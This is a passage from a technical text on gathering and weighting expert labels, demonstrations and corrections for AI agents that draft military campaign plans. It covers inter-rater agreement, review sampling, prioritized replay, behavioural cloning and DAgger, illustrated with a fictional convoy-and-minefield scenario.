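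The experts found it hardest to turn ideas such as "flank" and "sufficient force" into distances and numbers. They also made logical errors without noticing. One officer meant to record that a plan is good if it contains no attack on a city, but he entered a rule that a plan is good if it contains an attack somewhere other than a city. His rule would give credit to a plan that attacks both a city and a bridge, although he meant to withhold it. Testing each new rule on a few plans with known answers would catch many such errors.

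At the end, the officer compared SHAKEN's critique of one COA with the critique he had written by hand. He scored SHAKEN's critique on 16 criteria from −2 to +2, giving 11 positive scores and five negative ones. Another expert might have scored it lower, because the officer had written the rules behind it and had already revised them to bring them closer to his manual critique. Barker and colleagues estimated that the library would need a few hundred rules before a commander could learn anything from it that a quick look at the plan would not show.

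Rules may be easier to obtain from examples. Russ (2003), in *Rule Induction for Knowledge Acquisition in RKF*, reported that experts in a related evaluation entered only about five to seven rules each, and proposed that experts label examples and let software infer the rule. He tried this on roads that can carry military forces, for which the correct rule was a hard surface at least 4 metres wide. The software inferred both conditions but added a maximum width of 6 metres, because no road in the examples was wider. An expert can delete such a limit in seconds if the rule is readable. A second step in Russ's program also removed the limit, by dropping every condition that did not exclude a bad example.

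### Who should label

Serving planners know the current forces, doctrine and software, so their labels are the closest to what a headquarters would accept today, but they have little time and change posts often. Retired officers can give a project whole weeks, as the SHAKEN experts did, and a junior officer's career does not depend on agreeing with them. Retired officers' knowledge of procedure and coordination stays current longer than their knowledge of enemy tactics or missile ranges. It therefore makes sense for them to label the structure of plans and for serving officers to check anything that depends on current equipment or threats.

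An expert's function matters as well as their experience. Blythe and Gil had criteria for air campaign plans from two groups of experts. The senior planners' criteria covered the whole range of faults in the catalogue, while the logisticians' dealt mainly with individual objectives and whether the force could support them. Neither group could have replaced the other. For Varra, a logistician should label the loading, a mine warfare officer the crossing and an airlift planner the flights. Someone with joint headquarters experience then has to judge whether the parts fit together, because each specialist could approve their part of a plan that fails as a whole.

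People can misjudge a plan when their experience is at the wrong level of command. An officer who has planned only company attacks may rate a campaign plan by how good its individual engagements are and fail to notice that the second shipload arrives too late.

### Training, criteria and adjudication

Before labelling starts, the team has to write down what each label means. Two officers could easily disagree about whether a plan is "viable", but they have a fair chance of reaching the same answer if the label is defined as "puts 9,000 tonnes ashore by day 10 with the listed ships and aircraft, and sends no cargo ship into an unswept strait". Under this definition neither draft is viable, because B's second loads arrive on day 11. The team also has to check experts' lists of criteria for gaps. Blythe and Gil classified 62 criteria for Army COAs that came from extensive interviews. Twenty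 of them concerned only whether individual statements in the plan were complete, and none concerned the order of operations.

New labellers should practise on plans that experienced officers have already discussed, and compare their reasons as well as their answers. In the actual labelling, at least two people should label a shared sample without seeing each other's labels, names or ranks, because a major may simply follow a colonel. They should not see the agent's own score for the plan either. Labelling only a sample twice limits the extra work. If a plan takes 20 minutes to label, 1,000 plans take about 333 hours, and a second opinion on a random fifth of them adds about 67 hours.

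When two labels conflict, an adjudicator reads both and the reasons for them, decides what to do and records why. The original labels should stay on file, because overwriting them would hide how hard the cases were. If adjudication leads to a new definition, someone also has to recheck the plans that officers labelled under the old one.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of plans on which two officers give the same label. It can flatter them when one label is much more common, because they would then often match by chance. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

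κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the raw agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each officer assigned labels at random in his or her usual proportions. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is equal to chance.

Suppose two officers judge 100 plans. They agree that 50 are viable and that 20 are not. Of the other 30, the first officer alone calls 15 viable, and the second officer alone calls the remaining 15 viable. Raw agreement is (50 + 20)/100 = 0.70. Each officer has called 65 plans viable and 35 not, so chance agreement is

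*p*ₑ = 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.4225 + 0.1225 = 0.545

and kappa is (0.70 − 0.545)/(1 − 0.545) = 0.155/0.455, or about 0.34. The officers have covered only a third of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. With 100 plans the figure is also imprecise, and an approximate 95 percent range runs from 0.14 to 0.54.

Kappa depends on the mix of plans as well as on the officers. If the officers had agreed on 70 viable plans and no unviable ones, with the same even split on the other 30, raw agreement would still be 0.70 but kappa would be about −0.18. A team should therefore publish the full counts and be wary of comparing kappas from an archive of mostly good plans with those from a deliberately difficult set. For ratings, weighted kappa counts 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5.

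Low agreement between officers limits what a later test can show. If two officers give the same label to 70 percent of plans, a program that copied the first officer perfectly would score only 70 percent when marked against the second. Raising that score to 75 percent might only bring the program closer to the second officer's habits.

It is hard to say what level of agreement between experts is normal for military plans. The Fort Leavenworth and SHAKEN trials did not report how often independent experts agreed when judging the same plan, and only one mission commander judged the air missions in the experiment by Craven and colleagues.

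### Error and legitimate disagreement

The officers may have disagreed on the 30 plans for different reasons. In 12 cases, for example, one officer might have overlooked a fact, such as the overloaded ships in draft A. In eight more, the definition might not have made clear whether a plan with an expected ship loss can count as viable. The officers might still disagree on the last ten after seeing the same facts and settling the definition. If the 20 resolved cases divide evenly between viable and not viable, agreement rises to 90 percent and kappa to about 0.78. The new kappa describes labels after discussion, so the original 0.34, which measures how well the officers agreed independently, should be reported alongside it.

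The ten remaining cases may reflect a real disagreement about risk. If the strait is clear, draft A with its loading corrected puts 11,000 tonnes ashore by day 10, including the air deliveries. If a mine sinks one ship on the first crossing, the total falls to 8,000 tonnes, and the crew may be lost too. Draft B risks no ship in unchecked water, but it puts only 6,500 tonnes ashore by day 10. One officer may prioritise the deadline and another the ships without either being mistaken.

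Averaging the scores would hide the officers' disagreement. If five officers give the corrected draft A a 5 and five give it a 1, the mean is 3, the same as if all ten had thought it mediocre. A learner trained on the mean would predict an opinion nobody held. It is better to keep each label with its reason and the condition it depends on, such as "acceptable if the commander will risk a ship". The agent then needs the commander's limit on risk as part of its input, so the choice stays with the commander rather than depending on which officers labelled the plans.

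Majority votes can also discard knowledge that only a minority has. If nine officers call the crossing viable and the one mine warfare specialist does not, the specialist may be the only person who knows how long minesweeping takes. Madison and colleagues note that most existing methods learn from a single person, or treat feedback from several people as if it came from one. They suggest weighting feedback by expertise or quality, and list conflicting feedback and important information held by a minority as unsolved problems. Weighting labellers by how often they agree with the group would make the problem worse in this example, because the specialist would get the least weight.

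### The UK evaluation with former planners

Experts can also disagree because they were taught different doctrine. In their 2024 conference paper *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence*, Turner, Leggatt and colleagues evaluated two prototypes from the Machine Speed Command and Control project of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. One prototype proposed "decisive conditions", a NATO term for circumstances or events that give a commander a marked advantage. NATO's definition allows for advantages over an opponent and for progress towards an operational objective. The project preferred a definition based on a fundamental but usually temporary change in the whole system's behaviour or physical state, and avoided fixed objectives. Officers trained on different definitions could reject each other's decisive conditions even if both had understood the plan correctly.

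In a laboratory study, two former operational-level planners used two prototypes to work through the 1943 Allied invasion of Sicily. The first prototype used a language model to identify groups with an interest in an issue and describe how each might see it. The second drafted decisive conditions and checked them against guidelines drawn from expert planners. Parts of the software that passed requests between the planners and the prototypes were unfinished, so researchers did the work of those parts themselves. The researchers also watched the planners work and interviewed them afterwards, so the judgements they recorded were closer to written critiques than to labels.

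The first prototype suggested groups that the planners had not considered. The planners had more doubts about the second prototype. Some of its suggestions were new and useful, but others seemed irrelevant or too tactical, and the planners spent extra time working out where the suggestions had come from. Turner and colleagues concluded that planners and software together did better than either would have done alone. The evidence for this is thin, because the planners belonged to the research team, had led the exercise that produced some of the input data and knew the scenario very well. The paper also gives no ratings or agreement figures, and the researchers expected the level of evidence to be low.

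They also argue that operational planning should aim for usefulness over accuracy, because complex problems have no single correct plan, and that the standard for AI output should perhaps be lower than in fields where an inaccuracy is critical. Prioritising usefulness is reasonable for decisive conditions, where a wrong suggestion can still prompt a better idea, but not for facts such as how many tonnes a ship can carry. Campaign plans are also not obviously low-risk, so a team that records usefulness should record factual errors separately.

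Planners found the second prototype's suggestions "too deductive" because the software worked mostly from the desired end state. Human planners derive decisive conditions mainly from the weaknesses they find in the central problem of a campaign, but the exercise records contained too little about those weaknesses for the software to do the same. Turner and colleagues recommend collecting the arguments behind each conclusion as well as the conclusion, and expect to find those arguments in the planners' conversations.

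## Deciding which cases get expert time and training weight

Officers seldom have time to read every plan an agent drafts, so a team has to choose which ones they review. Developers also choose how often the learner trains on each example it already has. These decisions are easy to confuse because both can be described as giving a case more attention. If a commander asks for more attention to mined straits, an officer might spend a week reviewing plans that cross them, or a developer might make the existing convoy examples come up ten times as often in training. The officer's reviews can teach the team something new, while the developer's change only makes the learner respond more strongly to examples it already had, including any mistakes in them.

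### Choosing plans for review

Suppose an agent has drafted 1,000 plans for variants of the Varra mission, and the officers have time to review 190. They could start with the plans in which the agent's choice was least certain. If its policy gives a probability of 0.48 to holding the ships until the minesweepers finish and 0.45 to sailing at once, the margin is 0.03, and the plan goes near the top of the list. Margins are easy to calculate, but they depend on the agent's own probabilities. If the agent gives 0.97 to sailing into an unswept strait, the margin is large, so the plan goes near the bottom of the list and the officers don't review it.

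A team can also train several agents and review the plans on which they disagree. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2026) adapts this idea to language models by picking questions on which even the highest agreement between models is low. Disagreement can expose an error one agent makes confidently, but only if the other agents do not share it. Agents trained on the same archive may well share it, for example if none of the archived convoys met mines.

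Novelty measures how far a mission lies from the training examples, so it doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. But it is hard to decide what counts as far. A slightly wider strait changes the numbers without changing the problem, while a new type of mine may not appear in the data at all. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), a study of self-driving cars, used predicted difficulty as a stand-in because its researchers found the rarity of a whole driving scenario hard to measure directly. *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes a predictor of this kind. Human labellers looked for realistic collisions and close calls in simulated drives and found them in about 5,600 of 145,000. A classifier then learned from those labels to score new situations, but no planning staff could label campaign plans on that scale.

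Another approach is to rank plans by the expected harm from a fault. A plan with a 2 percent chance of losing 4,500 tonnes at sea has an expected loss of 90 tonnes, while one with a 30 percent chance of losing a 100-tonne air delivery has an expected loss of 30 tonnes. The officers would review the first plan sooner, although it is probably sound. Experts have to estimate the harm, and the probabilities often come from the agent itself.

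### Why some reviews must be random

All of these rules direct officers to plans that somebody already had reason to suspect. Only a random draw shows how common faults are among the rest. Suppose the team flags 100 of the 1,000 plans using a mixture of these rules. Officers review all 100 and find 30 faulty. They also review 90 drawn at random from the other 900 and find two faulty.

Each plan in the random sample stands for ten unflagged plans, so the two faults represent about 20. The estimated number of faulty plans is therefore

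30 + 900 × (2/90) = 30 + 20 = 50

or 5 percent of the 1,000. The officers actually saw 32 faults in 190 plans, a raw rate of about 17 percent. A commander who was given the raw rate would think the agent more than three times as unreliable as it is. A screening program trained on the 190 reviewed plans without any adjustment could learn the same wrong rate.

The random sample also tests the flagging rule. If there are about 50 faulty plans and the rule caught 30, it missed about 40 percent. The missed plans are likely to include the agent's confident errors, such as sending out a convoy on an outdated assumption that every agent shares. Without the random sample, the team would know of 30 faults and have no evidence about the other 900 plans.

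At 20 minutes a plan, the random sample takes 30 hours, and reviewers find nothing wrong with 88 of the 90 plans. Spending those hours on the next 90 most suspicious plans would probably turn up more faults, but the team could not then estimate how many remained. Even 90 random reviews give only a rough estimate. With two faults found, an approximate 95 percent range for the unflagged group runs from 2 to 70 faulty plans, so the overall rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 10 percent. The calculation also no longer holds if officers make the sample less random, for example by swapping a tedious logistics plan for a more interesting one.

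### The demonstrations people chose to give

Experts also have to decide which missions to demonstrate, and they may be poor judges of what a learner needs. Hou et al. (2024) studied this in *Give Me an Example Like This*. They used a simulated task, much simpler than military planning at any level, in which a learner had to steer a point around obstacles to a goal. The 18 participants, recruited on a university campus, had up to five minutes of practice with a joystick. Each then gave 60 demonstrations, or the same total number of steps, under each of three methods.

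In one method, participants chose the starting positions they thought would help the learner most, and the learner trained only after they had finished. In another, the learner handed over control for a few steps whenever it was uncertain. In the third, called EARLY, the learner tracked how far its predictions of future reward had been wrong during its last 20 attempts. When the latest attempt was among the most uncertain 35 percent, it asked for a complete demonstration from the starting position with the largest average error.

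With EARLY, the learner settled at expert-level performance after about 54,000 simulated steps on average, compared with 69,000 when it handed over control and 93,000 when people chose the starting positions freely. Participants also spent less than half as much time on EARLY as on free choice, and rated it as less mentally demanding. Although all 18 participants had the same simple task, they described at least four ways of choosing positions. Nine said they had spread them evenly, two had picked them at random, three had begun evenly and then switched to random, and four had looked for "critical" positions from which several routes were equally good.

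Hou and Eiben conclude that people's choices differed greatly from the learner's needs and that this slowed learning. Their evidence for the difference is mainly a plot of one participant's demonstrations. The effect on learning speed is hard to isolate because the free-choice method also used a different learning algorithm and collected every demonstration before training began. In a separate test of that algorithm, a path-finding program gave demonstrations from random starting positions, and the learner needed about 97,000 steps. People's choices were therefore only slightly better than random ones, if at all, and the different algorithm may account for much of EARLY's advantage. A fairer test would train the same algorithm on both sets of demonstrations.

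The study gives planning teams a reason to check experts' choices of cases against the agent's errors, but not to let the agent choose the cases itself. At Varra, for example, an agent might never request a demonstration with missiles falling on the airfield if its simulator contains no missiles.

### Newer work on when to ask

Letting the learner choose which cases to label does not always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random selection with an uncertainty-based method for choosing which pairs of answers to label when training language models on preferences. The method picked the prompts on which a model's answers were least certain, then the pairs of answers that differed most in estimated quality. It gave little or no improvement over random selection in how often judges preferred the trained model's answers, and each cycle of selection and training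 took about 20 times as long. It did help one small, unstable model, Gemma-2B, which sometimes lost much of its general ability under random selection.

The judges were other AI models, and the models in training had at most 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The extra computing time also matters less when each label takes 20 minutes of an officer's time. But a planning team would still need evidence of some gain over a sensible baseline, such as a random draw.

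The value of going back to an expert during training can depend on what the expert knew when giving the original examples. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026) trained programs to assign arriving patients to physicians, using optimisation programs rather than people as the experts. Some experts were given all future arrivals in advance, while others planned for several possible futures or for a single forecast. Further queries during training helped mainly when the expert had known the future arrivals, because the learner lacked that information and could not copy the expert's decisions reliably. For the other experts, a single round of examples was usually enough. The experts that planned for several possible futures produced the best policies.

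Military examples can have the same flaw. An officer who writes a model plan for Varra after the exercise knows that the enemy mined the strait on day 4, and may place the minesweepers accordingly. Asking the officer to plan using only the reports available on day 0 could prevent many later queries.

These results do not show how to schedule officers' time. Madison and colleagues found that existing methods that limit queries or time apply to settings much simpler than command and control, and often use the limit only to decide when to stop. They want systems that also change the type of question, for example by asking for a quick choice between courses of action when time is short and for detailed feedback otherwise.

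### Training on some examples more often

Once examples are in the training set, developers can change how often the learner sees them. Many reinforcement learners keep a replay memory, a store of past experience from which they repeatedly draw material for training. In the simplest version, every item has the same chance of being drawn. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, gave each item *i* a priority *p*ᵢ and drew it with probability

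*P*(*i*) = *p*ᵢᵅ / Σₖ *p*ₖᵅ

where the sum covers the whole memory. The exponent α controls how strongly the priorities count. At α = 0 they have no effect, and at α = 1 an item with ten times the priority comes up ten times as often.

In the original method, the learner gives higher priority to items with larger prediction errors, which suggest that there is more to learn. Suppose the agent expects 70 points after sending the convoy, and one step later, with no points gained or lost, it lowers its forecast to 40 because of a report of mines. Ignoring the discount, the error is −30, so the priority is 30. On 49 Atari video games, this method raised the median score from 48 to 106 percent of the human level and improved results on 41 of them. But an item with a small error when first stored may not be used again for a long time, so a mistake the agent makes confidently early on can be missed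 in training, just as it is missed in review.

Experts can set priorities by hand instead. Suppose the memory holds 1,000 episodes, each a complete run of a mission, and missiles close the airfield in 20 of them. The experts give those 20 a priority of 10 and leave the rest at 1. With α = 1, the airfield episodes account for 200 of the total priority of 1,180, so their share of training draws rises from 2 percent to about 17 percent.

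### When importance weights cancel the emphasis

Drawing some episodes more often changes the result towards which training moves. Schaul and colleagues regard this as a bias and correct it by multiplying the update from each drawn item by an importance weight,

*w*ᵢ = (1 / (*N* × *P*(*i*)))ᵝ

where *N* is the number of items in the memory and β sets the strength of the correction. At β = 0 there is none. At β = 1, the correction is complete, for the same reason that each random review above counted ten times: the weight makes up for the item's chance of being drawn.

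In the example, the chance of drawing a given airfield episode is 10/1,180, so its weight at β = 1 is 1,180/(1,000 × 10) = 0.118. An ordinary episode has a weight of 1.18. The airfield episodes come up ten times as often, but each draw has a tenth of the effect. If *g*ᵢ is the update from episode *i*, the average weighted update is

Σᵢ *P*(*i*) × *w*ᵢ × *g*ᵢ = Σᵢ *P*(*i*) × *g*ᵢ / (*N* × *P*(*i*)) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *g*ᵢ

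which is what ordinary uniform drawing would give. The priorities have dropped out, and the airfield episodes are back to 2 percent of the expected update.

With partial correction, the emphasis on each episode shrinks from 10 to 10^(α(1 − β)). The table shows the effect on the 20 episodes, assuming all episodes produce updates of equal size.

| α | β | Emphasis per episode | Share of expected update |
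|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 times | 17% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 4.0 times | 7.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.3 times | 4.5% |
| Any | 1 | None | 2% |

The third row uses Schaul and colleagues' starting values for this version of their method. They raise β steadily to 1 by the end of training, so an officer who asked for tenfold emphasis would get about 2.3 times at the start and no extra emphasis at the end, possibly without anyone noticing.

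Even with full correction, the priorities can make training faster or steadier because the agent learns from the rare episodes earlier, more often and in smaller steps. However, *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) notes that the weights also slow the learning of the items that the priorities highlight. Developers therefore have to ask the experts what the emphasis is for. Full correction by the end of training is appropriate if the emphasis is only meant to help the agent learn sooner, but it defeats the purpose if the experts want the agent to accept slightly worse routine plans in return for better ones under missile attack.

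In that case, developers can leave β at 0 or state the emphasis openly in the formula that training minimises. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020) proved in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* that training with unequal draws has the same expected update as training with equal draws on a suitably changed formula. In some test environments, they replaced prioritised replay with such a formula without losing performance. An explicit weight helps oversight because an expert can find it and dispute it.

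Which cases the experts emphasise matters as much as how strongly they emphasise them. Suppose the 20 episodes are instead the ones in which a ship sank while crossing a swept strait, out of 1,000 such crossings. The true risk is 2 percent, so if the penalty for losing a ship is 20 points, the expected penalty is 0.4 points per crossing. If the sinkings get tenfold emphasis with no correction, 17 percent of crossings in the weighted data end in a loss, and the agent estimates the expected penalty at 3.4 points. If the penalty for a further day of minesweeping is 2 points, the agent will delay crossings that it should make immediately. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the same distortion with an abstract example. Experts can largely avoid it by choosing cases by circumstance rather than outcome, for example by emphasising every crossing of a mined strait, whether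 or not a ship was lost.

### Too much drilling and outdated priorities

There are good reasons to emphasise rare events, though much of the evidence comes from self-driving cars, which make decisions in seconds rather than over weeks. *Scaling Planning for Automated Driving using Simplistic Synthetic Data* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one rare scenario from training, in which a vehicle blocks the lane for no apparent reason, the collision rate in that scenario rose from 14 to 70 percent.

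But emphasising one group of examples leaves less training for the others. In the airfield example, tenfold priority cuts the ordinary episodes' share of draws from 98 to 83 percent, which may do little harm. A 500-fold priority would cut it to 9 percent, and the agent might then plan well under missile attack but lose its ability to schedule a routine convoy. *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (2022) found that extreme emphasis on difficult cases made a driving planner worse on the easiest ones, because these had become too rare in training. A graded schedule that favoured difficult cases but kept examples from the whole range addressed the problem.

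Targeted training can preserve routine performance. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) generated dangerous scenes aimed at the weaknesses of two driving planners, then trained the planners further on those scenes. Collision rates in a test of dangerous situations fell from 28.0 to 12.2 percent for one planner and from 37.5 to 19.2 percent for the other, while normal driving stayed largely intact. A military planning team can check whether its own agent's routine performance has held up by testing it on a fixed set of routine missions after every change in training emphasis.

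Priorities also go out of date. After an exercise in which missiles closed the airfield, experts may give those episodes ten times the usual priority and never revisit the setting. A year later, the agent may handle missile attacks well but still spend a sixth of its training on them. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in language models trained by trial and error, where old items with high priority continued to dominate training after they had stopped being useful. On a task of answering questions with a search engine, ordinary prioritised replay had a success rate of 34 percent, compared with 51 percent without replay.

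The remedy multiplies each priority by exp(−Δ/τ), where Δ is the item's age in training steps and τ sets how fast the priority fades. At τ = 500, a priority halves about every 347 steps. This raised success on the search task to 74 percent. The best τ varied by task. On a box-pushing puzzle, τ = 500 worked best and τ = 1,500 failed completely, while on a simple navigation task τ = 1,000 was best.

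Automatic fading suits an agent that has outgrown its old experience, but it happens whether or not the danger has passed. A case may lose its priority while the enemy still has its missiles. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018) describes the opposite policy, introduced in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), which keeps expert demonstrations in the memory permanently and gives them extra priority. This stops the agent's own attempts from crowding them out, but it would also preserve a convoy route chosen to avoid a missile battery that has since moved. Each priority that experts set by hand therefore needs a recorded reason and a review date, so that someone who knows the current threat can renew, lower or remove it.

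## Correcting agents trained on expert examples

Even an agent trained on well-chosen, carefully labelled examples will make mistakes when it plans on its own. If it learned by imitation, officers correct it mainly by supplying more examples. How much these help depends on which situations they cover and how the training method uses them.

### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning, the training on state-action pairs described earlier. It is ordinary supervised learning, with the expert's action as the correct answer. Given *N* recorded pairs of a state *s*ᵢ and an action *a*ᵢ, developers typically look for the policy π that minimises

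*L*(π) = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log π(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ)

If the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9, that pair adds about 0.11 to the sum. At a probability of 0.1, it adds 2.3. The formula scores each decision separately and does not include whether the mission succeeded.

An officer's correction adds one pair to the sum. Suppose that nine archived plans send the cargo ships out immediately in one situation, and an officer adds a tenth example in which they wait for the minesweepers. The sum for these ten pairs is lowest when the policy assigns a probability of 0.9 to sailing immediately and 0.1 to waiting. An agent that always takes the most probable action will still send the ships out immediately, so the correction has no visible effect. To change this, developers would have to remove the old examples or give the new one more than nine times the weight of each old one.

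### How one error leads to others

Suppose that in every plan the agent learned from, all three cargo ships crossed to Varra and back together, with minesweepers ahead of them. On day 0 of a simulated mission, the agent makes a small mistake and holds one ship back for a day to finish loading. On day 3, two ships are in port and the third is still at sea, which never happened in those plans. In them, ships in port meant the whole convoy had arrived, and the next order was to go home. The agent gives that order, and the minesweepers leave with the two empty ships.

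The third ship unloads on day 4 and follows alone. By then the enemy has mined the strait behind the others, and the ship hits a mine and sinks. The second crossing can now carry 3,000 tonnes instead of 4,500. The original mistake delayed one ship by a day, but it took the agent into situations where it had no examples to copy, and its errors there did far more damage. Researchers call this compounding error. A test on held-out expert plans would not reveal it, because the convoy never splits in those plans either.

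### The classical bounds

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how large the damage can be. Let *T* be the number of decisions in a mission, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the agent's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations the expert reaches. If *J* is the expected total cost of a mission, behavioural cloning guarantees that

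*J*(agent) ≤ *J*(expert) + *T*²ε

With 50 steps and an error rate of 1 percent, the extra cost can be as high as 50² × 0.01 = 25, half the maximum possible cost of a mission. This can happen if the agent gets the first decision wrong half the time and every later one right, which gives an average error rate of 0.5/50, or 1 percent. If a wrong first decision ruins all 50 steps, half the missions have an extra cost of 50, and the average over all missions is 25. If the errors are spread evenly and the agent never recovers from one, the average extra cost is about 11.

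Ross and colleagues also proposed a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, in which experts label situations that the agent itself has reached. Its bound is

*J*(agent) ≤ *J*(expert) + *uT*ε + a constant

where *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert makes every later decision. With *u* = 1, the extra cost is at most 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, before the constant. But if one wrong action can sink a ship that the mission depends on, *u* may be close to 50, and the bound is back to 25.

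The DAgger bound also assumes enough rounds of labelling and a training method that performs nearly as well over all the rounds as the best single policy. Its ε is the error rate of that best policy in the situations the agents reached during training. Those situations may be harder than the ones the expert reached, so an agent with a 1 percent error rate on expert plans may have a higher rate in them. The comparison between 25 and 0.5 holds only if the two rates are equal.

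Neither bound guarantees a good plan, because both measure the agent against the expert. If the expert always sends cargo ships into straits that haven't been swept for mines, an agent that copies this perfectly has an error rate of zero and satisfies both bounds, but it loses ships just as the expert would. The bounds also describe averages over many missions, so a particular mission could still end in disaster.

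*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that cloning can do better than the first bound suggests. Instead of taking the agent's error rate as given, the paper analyzes how many demonstrations the agent needs. It assumes that one of the policies the agent could learn matches the expert exactly, that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that one policy covers every step. Under these conditions, cloning with the logarithmic formula above needs demonstrations only in proportion to *T*, and questioning the expert during training cannot improve on this in general.

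Planning staffs are unlikely to meet these conditions. Officers differ from one another and often act on information missing from the agent's state, so no policy available to the agent can match them exactly. Foster and colleagues prove that growth with the square of *T* can be unavoidable without further assumptions when experts' choices vary. They also expect that questioning the expert during training has practical benefits that current theory does not capture.

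### DAgger as a review procedure

A planning team could run DAgger as a repeated review:

1. Developers run the current agent on a set of simulated missions and record the situations it reaches.
2. An expert looks at each situation and gives the action he or she would take next.
3. Developers add these pairs to all the earlier examples.
4. They retrain the agent on the whole collection and start again.

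In the Varra run, the officer would see two ships in port and one at sea on day 3. The officer might label this situation with the decision to keep the minesweepers at Varra until the third ship has unloaded. The next version of the agent would then have an example of what to do with a split convoy, which more copies of the archived plans could not have provided.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on video games. In a kart-racing game, a human expert supplied the correct steering. Cloning did not improve with more laps of expert driving, because the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, and after 15 rounds the agent no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., where a planning program was the expert, the cloned agent often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before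 reaching them and so never showed how to get free.

Letting the agent make every decision during the review can fill the collection with near-copies of a single failure. In the Mario game, the agent travelled slightly further (3,030 units compared with 2,980) when the expert made some of the moves in the early rounds. Ross and colleagues suggest that the expert's moves got Mario past the obstacles and produced more varied examples.

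DAgger can require many hours of expert labelling. If a team runs 20 missions of 50 decisions in each of five rounds, officers have 5,000 situations to label. At two minutes each, that takes about 167 hours. Labelling a random fifth would take about 33 hours and still represent the situations the agent reaches, though with fewer examples of the rare ones.

Whether repeated correction is worth the effort depends partly on the original examples. In patient-scheduling experiments by Gawas and colleagues, further queries to the expert through DAgger cut average cost by 8.5 percent, from 2,137 to 1,957, for an agent trained on an expert program that knew all future arrivals. The gain for agents trained on other experts was below 1 percent. But an agent that copied an expert planning for five possible futures had an average cost of 1,758 after a single round of training, so in this case a better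 expert helped more than repeated correction.

### Labelling a plan one would never have made

The kart expert only had to supply a steering angle for each image. An officer looking at a half-finished campaign plan has to work out where everything is, what each unit has orders to do and which options remain. The officer didn't choose the earlier moves, so he or she can't remember their purpose, and the agent may have had no purpose that anyone could state. Many officers would say they would never have split the convoy, which is true but gives the agent no action to learn.

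Experience may also help less in such situations. An officer who has planned many convoys may never have had to rescue one that was split by mistake. Two officers who agree on how to start the mission may therefore disagree on how to save it, so a second officer's label is more useful here than for a routine plan.

The usefulness of a label for one step also depends on the steps that follow. Keeping the minesweepers at Varra on day 3 makes sense if they escort all three ships home on day 4. If the agent sends them away on day 4 anyway, following the label delays two ships without protecting any. Officers can reduce this problem by labelling several consecutive steps or by describing the recovery they have in mind. They can also write a complete plan, and an untested proposal called AGAMOTTO would use the leader's own plan as the example. But a fresh plan starts from day 0 and may never include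 the split convoy.

A summary of how the mission reached day 3 would help the officer. But the screen should hide any information that isn't in the agent's state, such as where the simulator has placed mines, for the same reason that officers should not use hindsight when they write model plans.

### Taking over from the agent

In an intervention, the expert watches the agent and takes control when something goes wrong. The expert's recorded actions become training examples, as in DAgger, but they show a whole recovery by one person. This avoids the problem of a label that makes sense only if the right steps follow. Taking control also prevents further harm when the agent is controlling real equipment. However, the expert's actions create the later situations, so the recording does not show which situations the agent would have reached on its own.

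The expert must also notice the problem in time. An officer who takes over at Varra on day 5, when the third ship is already close to the mines, provides an example of an emergency turn, but the mistake that needed correcting was the order to the minesweepers on day 3. Steps where the officer did not intervene are ambiguous, because the officer may have approved of them or may not have been paying attention. Treating them all as expert choices would add the agent's errors to the examples. Like uncertainty-based review, variants of DAgger that call in the expert only when the agent's confidence is low miss errors the agent makes with high confidence.

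*Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Goecks, 2020), a dissertation supported by the US Army Research Laboratory, combines demonstrations, interventions and evaluations in a scheme called the Cycle-of-Learning. In an evaluation, a person judges the agent's performance without showing it what to do. The scheme reduces human involvement as the agent improves. The simulated tasks included avoiding collisions and landing a drone, which involve controlling one aircraft rather than planning an operation. Goecks reported that combining demonstrations with interventions took less data than ordinary supervised learning, and that the agent could then continue with reinforcement learning.

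*Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023) compared demonstrations with interventions in a tactical task. In a two-dimensional simulator, five friendly drones had to stop one intruder from reaching an airport's restricted zone. Eleven people took part, and about 80 percent reported no familiarity with drone control or defence. They first controlled all five drones themselves, then in a later round corrected drones that had already been trained. The researchers kept 500 winning games of each kind and used them to train new agents, which also learned from rewards for stopping the intruder.

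In the harder of two scenarios, agents trained with the corrected games won more than 80 percent of their test games after 1,000 training games, while agents trained without examples needed 5,000 or more. The corrected games also worked significantly better than the participants' own demonstrations, which were about as useful as 500 games recorded from a trained agent.

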